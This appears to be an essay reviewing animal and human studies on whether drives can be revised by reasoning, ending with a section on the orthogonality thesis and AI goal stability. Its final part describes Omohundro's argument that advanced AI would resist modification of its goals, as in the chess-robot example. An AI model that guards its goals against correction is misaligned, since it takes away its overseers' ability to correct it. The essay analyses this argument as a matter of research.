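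By then, 27 infants that had never tasted the bitter corn were old enough to eat corn. All but one ate the color their group preferred. Ten males had moved from a group that ate one color to a group that ate the other. These males had learned by tasting it that their new group's color was disgusting, yet all but one switched to it.

One explanation is that a newcomer uses the residents' behavior to judge what is good to eat in an unfamiliar place. In that case, his belief about blue corn changed but his liking for good food did not, as with the longed-for fruit in Hume's example. Alternatively, he may have wanted to do what the others were doing, which would be a second motive that he presumably had before he arrived. He may also have gone where the other monkeys were feeding and found that the corn there tasted fine.

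Testing a lone newcomer with no residents in sight would distinguish the last explanation from the others. None of the explanations requires a change in the monkeys' hunger or in what they found bitter. The males do show that an animal can set aside a preference based on its own bad experience without first having a good experience, which Balleine's rats could not do.

### Chili, which rats refuse and some chimpanzees like

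Corn without the bitter coating tasted good, so the monkeys only had to try it. Chili is a harder case because it continues to burn. Its capsaicin stimulates nerve endings that respond to painful heat. Nearly all mammals avoid it at first, but hundreds of millions of people come to enjoy it. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues tested whether other animals could too.

In 1979, Rozin, Leslie Gruss and Geoffrey Berk reported a long series of attempts to make rats like chili. They fed the rats spiced food for months, introduced the spice gradually, and paired it with recovery from a vitamin deficiency. Exposure alone, however long, did not get the rats to like chili. Pairing it with recovery weakened their aversion most. Rozin also studied dogs and pigs in a Mexican village that regularly ate spicy scraps, and found that they tolerated chili but did not prefer it.

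The exceptions were animals that lived closely with people. In 1983, Rozin and Keith Kennel described two captive chimpanzees that came to choose spicy crackers over plain ones after people had offered them spicy food. Two cases are enough to show that chimpanzees can develop such a preference, but not how common it is or what produces it.

Rozin's rats had nobody to learn from, and that, rather than lower intelligence, may explain the difference. Bennett Galef reported in 1989 that rats ate more of a peppery food after spending time with other rats that had eaten it.

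The chimpanzees' new taste goes further than the vervets' switch because the crackers presumably still burned, so the chimpanzees came to choose a sensation they had found unpleasant. Unless they ate the hot crackers to please the people who offered them, this is a change in what they liked for its own sake. It still seems to have come from repeated exposure in friendly company. There is no sign that the chimpanzees concluded from anything they knew that burning was worth having, and a companion's influence on a rat suggests that they didn't need to.

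### Monkeys that shock themselves

Some monkeys have kept pressing a lever when the only result was an electric shock. In 1968, Roger Kelleher and William Morse trained squirrel monkeys to press a lever for food, then arranged for the first press after every ten minutes to deliver a shock as well. When the researchers later stopped the food, the monkeys kept pressing, slowly at the start of each ten minutes and faster toward the end, as animals typically do when the reward is food. They would have received no shocks if they had stopped pressing.

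James McKearney got the same result that year with a different procedure. His squirrel monkeys first learned to press a lever to postpone shocks. He then added a shock for the first press after ten minutes, and finally removed the shocks that pressing had postponed. The monkeys kept pressing, even though they now received only the shocks that their own presses produced.

The effect of the shock depended on the rule for delivering it, even if it counts as a reward under a definition that includes anything that keeps an animal working. Kelleher and Morse added an eleventh minute to each cycle in which every press delivered a shock. The monkeys largely stopped pressing during that minute, although the same shock kept them pressing under the other rule in the same session. In 1978, James Barrett and Roger Spealman reported that squirrel monkeys would respond to produce shocks and, over the same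 period, respond to end them, which they should not do if they had come to like shocks.

A leftover habit explains part of this. McKearney's monkeys had learned that pressing kept them safe, and a monkey that never stops pressing can't find out that stopping is safe too. Each shock may also have reminded them that the danger was real. On this account, they feared shock as much as before, and that fear made them press. But if the pressing were only a leftover habit, it should not have depended on the shocks. In later work by McKearney, pressing gradually stopped when he turned off the shocks and returned when he restored them. The account also fits Kelleher and Morse's monkeys less well, because those monkeys had been working for food.

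Shocks can provoke some behavior directly. In a 1967 experiment, Morse, Kelleher and Ross Mead found that shocked squirrel monkeys pulled at their leashes, and kept pulling when doing so delivered the shock. Dayan and Berridge cite this as a case where a Pavlovian response may persist even though it brings more punishment, like the pigeon's pecking at a key even though pecking makes it lose grain. A monkey that has learned to expect a shock at about ten minutes could become agitated as that time approaches and attack the nearest object, which is the lever. This would explain the rising rate of pressing without assuming that the monkey wanted anything new.

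Neither explanation covers every result, and both may be true of the same monkey. A monkey that had come to want the shock would learn an unfamiliar action to get it, even without a history of pressing for food or safety. In these experiments, the behavior depended on that history.

### Means that become ends

The American psychologist Gordon Allport thought that such histories could leave a person with new motives. In a 1937 paper he called this functional autonomy. An activity begins as a means to something else, then becomes an end and no longer depends on the original motive. For example, a former sailor longs for the sea, although he first went there to earn a living and now has plenty of money. A miser who learned thrift in poverty goes on hoarding when rich. Allport was mainly concerned with adult humans, but he offered some evidence from animals, including rats that kept scratching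 their ears after the original irritation was gone.

If Allport was right, animals might gain new goals as they learn, even if their inborn drives stay the same. The scratching rats are poor evidence for this, because a habit would persist in the same way without a motive of its own. The crows that seem to enjoy using sticks are no better, since they may have inherited the enjoyment. Allport's critics could also say that the miser still gets something from his money, such as a feeling of safety.

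Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, show how hard it is to tell a habit from a motive. They confirmed Balleine's finding, but the effect of tasting the pellets when full depended on how long the rats had trained. When a well-practiced rat keeps pressing after tasting food it no longer wants, the pressing is more likely to be a habit than something the rat has come to love for its own sake.

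The sailor's longing is harder to explain as habit, because a habit of sailing would appear on a ship, whereas a man who longs for the sea will take a train to the coast. We can test for a similar desire in an animal by seeing whether it will learn something new to get what used to be only a means to an end. Sign-tracking rats do this when they work to make the lever appear, but they came to want the lever through conditioning. The sailor may also have come to love the sea just by spending years on it.

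## Brain, hormone and breeding studies: what alters a drive directly

The sign-tracking rats came to like a lever over several days of conditioning. Experimenters can change what an animal seeks much faster, and without teaching it anything, by acting on the hypothalamus. This small region at the base of the brain helps control hunger, thirst, mating and the care of young.

### Making a fed mouse hungry

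AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus, become more active the longer an animal goes without food. In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), Yexica Aponte and colleagues used a technique called optogenetics, giving these cells a light-sensitive protein so that light shone into the brain made them fire. Activating only 800 of the neurons made mice eat voraciously within minutes. The effect grew with the number of cells, the rate of the flashes and the length of stimulation. The mice ate rather than drank, although they had no training and had never been stimulated this way before.

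Krashes, Koda and colleagues, in *Rapid, reversible activation of AgRP neurons drives feeding behavior in mice*, give good evidence that the light made the mice want food and didn't just set off chewing and swallowing. They used a drug to activate the same neurons in six well-fed mice that had learned to poke their noses into a hole for pellets. Each pellet required more pokes than the last, and the mice kept going about as long as mice that had fasted. Four mice also moved around more when there was no food in the cage, as if searching for it, but not when food was present.

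The mice received pellets as they worked, so they could discover during the test how good the pellets had become. Rats trained when full couldn't taste the food during their test, which would explain why they didn't work harder the first time they were hungry at the lever.

*Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, a review, reports that adult mice starve if researchers destroy their AgRP neurons, but that destroying these neurons in newborns has little effect on feeding. A young brain can apparently develop hunger without them.

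### From attacking pups to grooming them

In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) reversed an animal's response to infants. Virgin male laboratory mice typically attack pups. The researchers studied cells that produce the signaling molecule galanin in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. These cells become active when mice of either sex look after pups.

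The researchers activated the cells with light whenever a virgin male touched a pup with his snout. Six males attacked in 2 of 18 trials with the light and in 18 of 19 without it. With the light on, they often groomed the pup at length. The same light had no significant effect on males that lacked the light-sensitive protein.

Destroying the cells had roughly the opposite effect. Only 2 of 14 mated males that had lost more than half of them cared for pups three weeks after mating, compared with 9 of 12 males with the cells intact. Some virgin females with similar losses attacked pups. Mothers with similar losses mostly failed to fetch their pups but didn't attack them, so something else must restrain aggression in animals that have mated. Destroying a similar number of cells of another type in the same area did not affect parenting.

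The light produced only part of normal parental care. It made males groom pups but not carry them to the nest, and it made fathers spend less time crouching over them. It also reduced fighting between males. A male that grooms a pup in front of him may not want pups enough to seek them out, but mother rats clearly do. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) describes experiments in which female rats pressed a lever for access to pups, sometimes at higher rates than for cocaine.

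Male mice also switch from attack to care naturally. Wu and colleagues found that males still attacked pups 10 to 12 days after mating. On days 17 to 20, shortly before their own pups were due, none attacked and half cared for the pups. On days 25 to 27, all the males tested were caring. Earlier research traced the change to ejaculation, which starts a delay about as long as a pregnancy. A male that meets pups after this delay has probably fathered them, but he doesn't need to work this out. Many virgin males with a genetic defect in the organ that detects certain chemical signals also cared for pups, so the capacity for care seems to be present in a male's brain before he mates.

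### Animals without a cortex

The cortex, the outer layer of the brain's hemispheres, contributes much of a mammal's capacity for planning and flexible learning. Wants such as hunger can apparently survive the loss of most of it. In 1892 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz described a dog that had lived for 18 months after he removed most of its hemispheres. It walked about, grew restless when hungry and ate food that touched its muzzle, but it could not find food for itself.

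In a more systematic experiment reported in 1981, Michael Murphy, Paul MacLean and Sue Hamilton destroyed the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, in newborn hamsters. The animals still developed the usual behavior of their species, including mating and maternal care. Hamsters that also lost some older cortex along the midline did not play when young and were poorer mothers. The cortex may matter more in rats, since Frank Beach found in 1937 that the more cortex mother rats had lost, the worse they cared for their young. Surgery at birth also gives the rest of the brain time to compensate, so the hamsters don't show what an adult would lose.

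Smaller injuries can separate a want from the actions that normally serve it. In 1998, Balleine and Dickinson reported that rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, could still learn to press a lever for food. After filling up on the food, these rats lost interest in eating it, as normal rats do, but in a test without food they kept pressing the lever as if they still wanted it.

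Wanting and problem solving therefore depend partly on different systems, and researchers can damage one while largely sparing the other. But the two also affect each other. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* reports that AgRP neurons fall quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before it takes a bite. A cue that food is coming can change the activity of cells that help make the mouse hungry. The mouse still eats, and the paper proposes that the neurons send a signal that outlasts their firing.

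Hunger also influences learning. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* describes mice that later ate more in a particular setting, but only if they had been hungry when they learned about it. The cortex also contributes to parental care. Jamieson and Kohl report that female mice need the left auditory cortex to recognize pup calls and use them to find pups efficiently. Learning and perception therefore help determine when a drive operates and what it is directed at, but none of these mice stopped wanting food or pups because of something they had worked out.

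### Becoming a mother

Pregnancy changes a female's response to pups for much longer than a flash of light does. Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023), in *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, repeatedly tested ten female mice with pups. As virgins, the mice took about eight minutes on average to fetch a pup. On day 18 of pregnancy, shortly before giving birth, they took about 40 seconds. Females without ovaries did not improve in this way over a similar period. Females that met pups for the first time on day 18 also cared for them more, so practice can't explain the change. Most of the changes lasted at least a month after the birth, when hormone levels had returned to normal.

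The researchers then removed either the estradiol receptor or the progesterone receptor from the galanin neurons alone. Losing either receptor prevented pregnancy from improving care, and the deficit remained after the females gave birth. In normal mice, estradiol temporarily made these neurons quieter at rest but easier to excite, while progesterone caused them to form lasting new connections. The groups in this experiment were small, with 5 to 13 mice each. Virgin laboratory females often care for pups to some extent, so the hormones mostly strengthened an existing tendency. Most wild virgin females kill pups, and the change from killing to caring may involve more than these two hormones.

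Living with pups can have some of the same effects on maternal care as the hormones of pregnancy. Virgin female rats find unfamiliar pups aversive, but begin to look after them after continuous exposure. We have no reason to think that this change comes from reasoning about the pups' needs.

Mothers also become temporarily more aggressive while nursing. Stagkourakis, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Maternal aggression driven by the transient mobilisation of a dormant hormone-sensitive circuit*, trace this to cells in the hypothalamus that also play a role in fights between males.

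Hunger can end a virgin female mouse's tolerance of pups within hours. Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, found that about 60 percent of virgin females attacked pups after going without food, and that letting them eat again reduced the attacks. The females didn't seem to mistake pups for food, because food quiets AgRP neurons, and theirs became more active when they investigated a pup. The attackers also weren't hungrier than the females that didn't attack, judging by how much they ate and by a hunger hormone in their blood.

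AgRP neurons have branches that reach the medial preoptic area. When Cao and colleagues stimulated these branches for 30 minutes, all five fed mice attacked pups, but 15 minutes of stimulation did not cause attacks. Whether a hungry mouse attacked also depended on its ratio of progesterone to estradiol. The share of hungry mice that attacked ranged from 32 to 70 percent across the reproductive cycle. Removing estradiol receptors from the preoptic area raised that share to 100 percent, when 40 percent was expected, and removing progesterone receptors lowered it to 23 percent, when 53 percent was expected. Neither change made fed mice attack. So one drive, hunger, can reverse how an animal treats pups, the object of another drive, and the animal's hormones help determine whether that happens.

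### Voles that bond without oxytocin receptors

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth and nursing, long seemed essential to the bond between mates in prairie voles. These small rodents form lasting pairs, unlike the related montane voles. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* notes that prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in brain circuits involved in reward. According to *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, infusing oxytocin into females' brains made them prefer a partner to a strange male, and a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors prevented this.

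It was therefore a surprise when Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to create three lines of voles without a working receptor and found that they still formed bonds. Each vole lived with a mate for seven days and then had a choice between the mate and a stranger. In all three lines, both males and females spent more time huddling with their mates than with the strangers. They generally rejected strangers as normal voles do, although males of one line were not clearly more aggressive to strangers than to their mates.

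Voles without the receptor also spent about as much time with their pups as normal parents did. Mothers without it raised fewer pups to weaning, and those pups weighed less, probably because the mothers released less milk. When mouse mothers lack the receptor, all their pups die soon after birth because they get no milk.

The earlier drugs may have acted on something besides the oxytocin receptor. Alternatively, voles that lack the receptor from conception may develop another way to bond that isn't available to adults that suddenly lose its use. Berendzen and colleagues found no sign of compensation in the related hormone vasopressin, but they could not exclude subtler changes. The mice that ate normally after losing their AgRP neurons as newborns make the second explanation more plausible.

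The receptor still matters to how a bond begins. In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, females without the receptor were less friendly when they first investigated a strange male, and males without it were friendlier to a strange female. Even so, the females grew more affectionate toward their partners. A drive can evidently survive the loss of a component that seemed essential, so suppressing the drive in adults by blocking that component does not show that the drive depends on it in every animal.

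### Breeding foxes that seek people out

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) explains that he started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. Experimenters put a hand into each fox's cage, and Belyaev bred from the foxes that reacted less fearfully. Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the experiment, wrote in 1999 that only about 4 or 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females in each generation became parents. The experimenters did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any tameness would be due mainly to breeding.

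By the tenth generation, Trut reported, 18 percent of the cubs belonged to what she called the elite, which whimpered for attention and sniffed and licked the experimenters. By the twentieth, the figure was 35 percent. A standard formula in genetics shows how selection of this kind adds up:

R = h²S

Here S is how much tamer the chosen parents are than the average fox, h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and R is how much tamer the next generation is than the previous one. Trut estimated that about 35 percent of the variation in the foxes' reaction to people was genetic. If the chosen parents scored 2 points above average on a tameness scale, their offspring would score about 0.7 points higher than the previous generation. Ten generations of such selection would add about 7 points, without any fox becoming tamer during its own life.

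Lord and colleagues show that the founders of Belyaev's fox experiment descended from farm foxes bred in eastern Canada since the late 1800s, though people often describe the experiment as making wild foxes almost like dogs in ten generations. In 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry. Researchers tested 24 of the experiment's foxes, and mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring, pointed to Canadian ancestry in all of them. Old photographs suggest that the Canadian foxes were already unusually friendly, and Belyaev preferred exceptionally calm founders, so he had plenty of variation to select from. When he tried to start with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

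*Being a Dog*, a 2023 review, says that breeders had selected the Canadian foxes for docility for more than 50 generations. Lord and colleagues found no reports of deliberate selection for friendliness, though experts at the time thought docile foxes were more fertile.

Lord and colleagues mostly criticize another claim, that selecting for tameness alone also produced white patches, floppy ears and curly tails. White patches occurred in 12 percent of selected foxes and 1 percent of unselected ones, but such differences can arise by chance in small populations, and some of the traits had already appeared in Canada. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but calls their criteria for a domestication trait too restrictive. The dispute matters little to the question of drives, because Lord and colleagues agree that the selected foxes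 differ genetically in their social behavior. The foxes' history therefore undermines the claim about wild foxes much more than the claim that breeding changed how foxes respond to people.

Breeding may have changed the foxes' fear and when it develops, without creating a new desire for human company. The selected foxes differ in the timing of the period when cubs form social attachments. A cub that stays unafraid for longer has more time to grow attached to people, much as male lambs raised by goats came to prefer goats. Early experience could then have directed an existing desire for company toward people.

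### Rigid against what?

A virgin male mouse's hostility to pups can change even if he has attacked them in trial after trial. Activating a few of his brain cells with light can suppress the attacks almost at once, and mating can end them within three weeks. Neither gives him evidence about pups. He has learned nothing that would justify grooming a pup when the light is on and attacking it when the light is off, so the change cannot be a revision based on evidence.

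A drive can therefore resist an animal's own reasoning and still be easy to change from outside. Breeding reduced the foxes' fear of people over generations, and selection reduced the simulated creatures' interest in coins. An appetite drug can weaken hunger in a person who has failed to reason it away, and further training might change the goals of an AI system whose own problem solving had not changed them. The ease of changing a drive from outside is therefore poor evidence of whether the animal, person or AI system that has it could change it by thinking.

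Animals can also change their own drives without meaning to. Mating reliably makes a male mouse gentler with pups after a delay, but nothing suggests that he mates for that reason.

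## Evidence from humans who try to change their own desires

People, unlike mice, sometimes try to change what they want. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish the craving would go away. If better thinking ever leads an animal to revise its ends, we should expect to see this in humans, who can examine their wants, argue about them and ask for help with them.

### Desires about desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that wishes like the smoker's separate people from other animals. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have a certain desire a second-order desire. Course notes from Pomona College illustrate the distinction with his example of a doctor who treats addicts and might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt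 said that someone has a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

Frankfurt called a creature with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". He thought all nonhuman animals, young children and some adults were wantons. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. Frankfurt compared an unwilling addict with a wanton one. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to prevail. When he takes the drug anyway, he feels that something other than himself has moved him. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which prevails.

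A jay can't ask whether hiding food is worth wanting, which would explain why even a clever one never gives it up. But an unwilling addict condemns his craving and still has it, so judging a desire is not enough to change it. And if he condemns the craving because it is ruining his marriage, a follower of Hume can say that he is weighing it against another desire, which he didn't reason his way into either.

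Frankfurt did not test his claim about animals, and some philosophers think he drew the line in the wrong place. Beauchamp and Wobber (2014) argue in *Autonomy in chimpanzees* that chimpanzees act autonomously when they start an intentional action themselves and nothing else controls them. According to Faunalytics' summary of the paper, they object that theories requiring higher-level desires would exclude many plainly autonomous human actions. That seems right, because most people eat lunch without considering whether they want to act on their hunger. But a chimpanzee could be autonomous in this sense without ever questioning its appetite.

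The philosophers Giacomo Melis and Susana Monsó make the bolder claim that some animals can evaluate their own reasons. *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons* (Niederl and Virányi, 2026) examines the evidence, including an experiment with dogs. A person pointed reliably to the container with food, then sometimes pointed to an empty one, then pointed reliably again. By then the dogs tended to ignore this person, although they followed a newcomer's pointing. Perhaps they had judged the first person unreliable, which would be a thought about evidence and not just about food. Niederl and Virányi reply that each empty container could have weakened the dogs' association between that person's pointing and food. They suggest testing whether an animal can learn from others that a source is unreliable, without first being misled by it. A dog that passed would show that it can question a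 belief, but it might still be unable to question a desire.

### Hunger and attraction that outlast a decision

During the Second World War, 36 conscientious objectors agreed to go hungry so that scientists could learn how to feed starving civilians. Ancel Keys and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota selected them from more than 400 applicants, according to Science Norway's *The starved men developed symptoms resembling eating disorders*. For six months the men ate about half their usual calories. *They starved so that others be better fed* (2005), a history of the experiment, reports that most lost more than a quarter of their weight and many became weak, apathetic and irritable.

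They also became preoccupied with food. An article in Maze, a publication hosted by the University of St Andrews, quotes one volunteer, Harold Blickenstaff, who lost interest in love scenes at the movies but noticed whenever the characters ate and what they ate. Another, Marshall Sutton, took his girlfriend to an expensive restaurant just to enjoy watching her eat.

The men's convictions kept them largely to the diet, but their interest in food grew. This is suppression, though it was less self-serving than that of the chimpanzees that distracted themselves with toys to get more candy, because the volunteers earned no extra food by holding out. The experiment was not designed to test whether people can reason hunger away, since the men had agreed to be hungry, not to stop wanting food. Their hunger was also extreme because their bodies were wasting, and a milder hunger might be easier to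 talk oneself out of.

Other people have tried to change the desire itself. The American Psychological Association's *Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation* (2009) reviews research from 1960 to 2007 on attempts to turn same-sex attraction into attraction to the other sex. The association regards same-sex attraction as a normal and positive variation that needs no treatment. But many of the people who sought change wanted it badly, so in Frankfurt's terms they had a strong second-order volition. According to a resolution by the association, recent studies mostly involved white men who were seriously distressed by their attractions and said religion was extremely important to them.

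Lasting change was uncommon. In the best studies, participants continued to feel same-sex attractions, and researchers could not confirm any significant shift toward the other sex. Some participants became less physically aroused by sexual stimuli, but few studies gave strong evidence that changes in the laboratory carried over into daily life. Some people also suffered harm, including depression, suicidal thoughts and a loss of all sexual feeling.

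Only one of the early experiments, published in 1974, compared treated people with untreated people, and several used conditioning, such as pairing sexual images with electric shocks. The review is therefore better evidence about how treatment affects attraction than about how reflection does. Still, the participants had usually reflected a great deal before seeking treatment, and their attractions had persisted. Religion News Service reports that some participants felt better able to control their urges, and that the association distinguishes a person's orientation from the identity they adopt. Conviction seems to have influenced what people did and how they described themselves more than whom they were attracted to.

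### Vegetarians who come to find meat disgusting

Moral conviction may affect appetite more when the appetite is for a particular food. *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (Rozin, Markwith and Stoess, 1997) compared 36 people who had first avoided meat for moral or ecological reasons with 26 who had first avoided it for their health. Participants reported how offensive they found meat, whether the thought of eating it nauseated them, and how much they would like a favorite soup after a drop of meat broth, too small to taste, had fallen in. On a combined disgust scale with a maximum of 13.5, the moral group averaged 9.9 and the health group 6.9.

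Disgust usually came after the decision to avoid meat. About 53 percent of the whole sample agreed that they now avoided meat because it was disgusting, but only 14 percent said disgust had been one of their first reasons.

Rozin and colleagues also expected the moral group to dislike the taste, smell, texture and look of meat more, but found no reliable difference, even though moral conviction was associated with revulsion at the idea of eating it. The groups averaged 13.4 and 15.5 out of 36 for liking. Both averages are low, so people in either group might have lost their taste for meat or never had much of one.

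A survey cannot show that the conviction caused the disgust, because people who are easily disgusted might give up meat and find moral reasons afterward. *Disgust sensitivity and meat consumption* (Fessler, 2003) tested this idea with 945 adults and found that people who were more easily disgusted tended to eat more meat, the opposite of what it predicts. But *The relationship between meat disgust and meat avoidance* (Becker, Kozmér and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which disgust led meat eaters to see meat as a moral issue, and interviews with vegetarians who gave up meat after one revolting meal.

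Becker and colleagues also found that eating less meat may itself make meat disgusting. They followed 40 meat eaters who planned to give it up for January. Only 11 avoided it completely, but those who cut down more became more disgusted by pictures of ordinary cooked meat. Without a comparison group, we can't rule out that growing disgust made it easier to cut down. If abstaining does produce disgust, a conviction could change a person's feelings indirectly, by first changing what they eat. Someone who gave up meat because of its price might also come to find it disgusting.

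In 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported an experiment testing whether discussing the ethics of eating meat changes what students buy. They assigned 1,332 university students to read and discuss an article on either the ethics of eating meat or giving to charity, and obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. Before the lesson, 52 percent of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterward, the figure fell to 45 percent for students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 percent for the others.

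This comes close to a test of whether people can revise a desire, because the two groups differed in the arguments they had considered, not in what they had been fed. But some students also watched a video, so images or emotion could have contributed. We also can't tell from the receipts what the students wanted. A student who ordered the bean burrito may still have longed for the beef, which would mean the desire was suppressed rather than revised.

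Together, these studies make it plausible that an argument can lead a person to stop eating meat and eventually to stop wanting it. That would go beyond the animal experiments, where illness, early experience or company changed an animal's tastes. But a vegetarian still gets hungry and enjoys food, so this is mostly a redirection of appetite, started by reasoning. A Humean can also name a deeper desire in advance, such as concern for animals, and check whether it influences the vegetarian's other choices, such as whether to buy leather. To refute Hume, the argument would have to work on someone who didn't already care about anything it appealed to.

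### Sex without reproduction

Contraception defeats the evolutionary function of the sex drive. Selection favored ancestors who wanted sex, because sex led to children, and hundreds of millions of people now use contraception to have sex without conceiving. Some people take this as proof that humans have escaped the goals evolution gave them.

Couples who use contraception still want sex as they did before, though. They have found a way to have it without a consequence they don't want at the time. This takes knowledge of cause and effect that no other animal is known to have, but the knowledge serves the same drive. In simulations by Griffioen and colleagues, agents with a separate reward for mating had no desire for offspring as such. The human sex drive works in a similar way, so people can satisfy it without reproducing, much as saccharin satisfies the taste for sweetness without supplying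 calories.

Using contraception is not evidence that people have changed their desires. Most couples who use it haven't given up the goal of spreading their genes, because few people ever had that goal. Many do want children, and they may use contraception to have them later or to have fewer. A person who longed for children but stopped wanting them after thinking about what parenthood involves would be a more likely example of a changed desire.

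### Reducing appetite with a drug

People who can't argue themselves out of hunger can now reduce it with a drug. Semaglutide mimics GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after meals, and acts partly on brain areas that control appetite. A 2021 trial by John Wilding and colleagues enrolled 1,961 adults with obesity, or with excess weight and a related health problem. They received weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo, along with advice on diet and exercise. After 68 weeks, the semaglutide group had lost an average of 14.9 percent of their weight, and the placebo group 2.4 percent.

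Weight loss alone doesn't show that people wanted food less. About 44 percent of those on the drug reported nausea, compared with 17 percent on the placebo, and a person who feels sick may eat less of food they would otherwise enjoy. A smaller trial by Martin Friedrichsen and colleagues in 2021 measured appetite more directly. After 20 weeks, people on semaglutide ate 35 percent less than people on a placebo at a lunch where they could eat as much as they liked. They also reported less hunger, fewer and weaker cravings, and better control over their eating. These results fit a change in the drive to eat better than an effort to resist it.

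The change seems to last only as long as the treatment. Wilding and colleagues followed 327 people from their trial for a year after the injections and lifestyle advice stopped. Those who had taken semaglutide had lost 17.3 percent of their weight, and they regained about two-thirds of what they had lost. Weight also depends on how much energy the body uses, so regain is an imperfect measure of returning appetite. But it is what we would expect if the drug had been suppressing an otherwise intact drive.

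Semaglutide can reduce hunger without any reasoning by the patient. In 1996, researchers reported that injecting GLP-1, the hormone it mimics, into the brains of rats made them eat less, and rats don't reason about their weight. A patient's reasoning explains why they take semaglutide, but the drug is what makes them less hungry. Taking the drug therefore falls short of revising a desire in the strict sense, even though the patient has weakened a basic drive on purpose. Ainslie's pigeons, by comparison, pecked a key that removed a temptation, but they did not change their appetite for grain.

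### What people have that other animals apparently lack

The students who bought less meat had read an article arguing against eating it. Language lets people learn a reason without the experience that would otherwise condition them, and it lets them explain afterward what changed their minds.

Language may also be necessary for judging one's own wants in the way Frankfurt described. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock, whose view is discussed in Niederl (2021), accepts that animals can act for reasons but doubts that they can reflect on those reasons, because reflection seems to require the concept of a reason. On this view, a hungry dog can have a reason to go to its bowl without being able to ask whether its hunger is a good reason.

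Semaglutide lets people weaken a desire as well as reflect on it. Some animals eat plants that seem to relieve illness, but nobody has shown that an animal takes a substance in order to want something less. Patients can do this because other people worked out how appetite works and wrote it down. Even then, they choose which desire to weaken based on their other desires, and the same might be true of an AI system that could edit its own goals. Someone who takes semaglutide to live longer, for example, is reducing their hunger to serve a wish to live that they probably never chose.

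## The argument from animals to goal stability in AI

Influential writers on AI safety hold that a machine could be extremely intelligent and want almost anything. They also predict that a capable machine would usually resist changes to its goals, unlike a person who takes an appetite drug to change one of their own desires. Animals are much better evidence about the first claim than about the second, although they can seem to support both because clever animals keep pursuing ends that their cleverness didn't give them.

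### Almost any goal at any level of intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

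Bostrom allows that a few combinations of intelligence and goals may be impossible or short-lived. A very simple mind may not have room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also doesn't claim that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they had in mind, or that every goal is reasonable. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares nothing about pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

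Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone would support the thesis, though Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that nobody could build, but he argues that physically possible agents would also serve as examples. Animals provide more modest ones. Male lambs raised by goats grow up to court goats, though they are presumably as bright as other lambs. Stimulating certain brain cells with light makes a male mouse groom a pup he would otherwise attack, and there is no reason to think it makes him cleverer. In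 these cases, the animal's goals change while its intelligence apparently stays the same. Intelligence can also vary while the goal stays the same, as when a crow builds a tool from four pieces to get the sort of reward a pigeon gets by pecking.

These examples cover only a small part of Bostrom's graph, since no animal has a final goal like counting grains of sand. He remarks that we would expect even an alien to care about things like food, injury and offspring if it had evolved, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Humans, who are much more intelligent than other animals, also have the strangest goals, such as proving theorems, and a skeptic could take this as a sign that intelligence affects what a mind wants. Animals therefore show that intelligence and goals can vary independently to some extent, but not that they can do so completely.

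The animal examples also can't show that a goal will last. The orthogonality thesis would be true even if every intelligent agent changed its final goal every week.

### Why a machine might guard its goals

The argument that an AI's goals will last comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) restates his view with the example of a robot that values only chess. The robot would resist being changed to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

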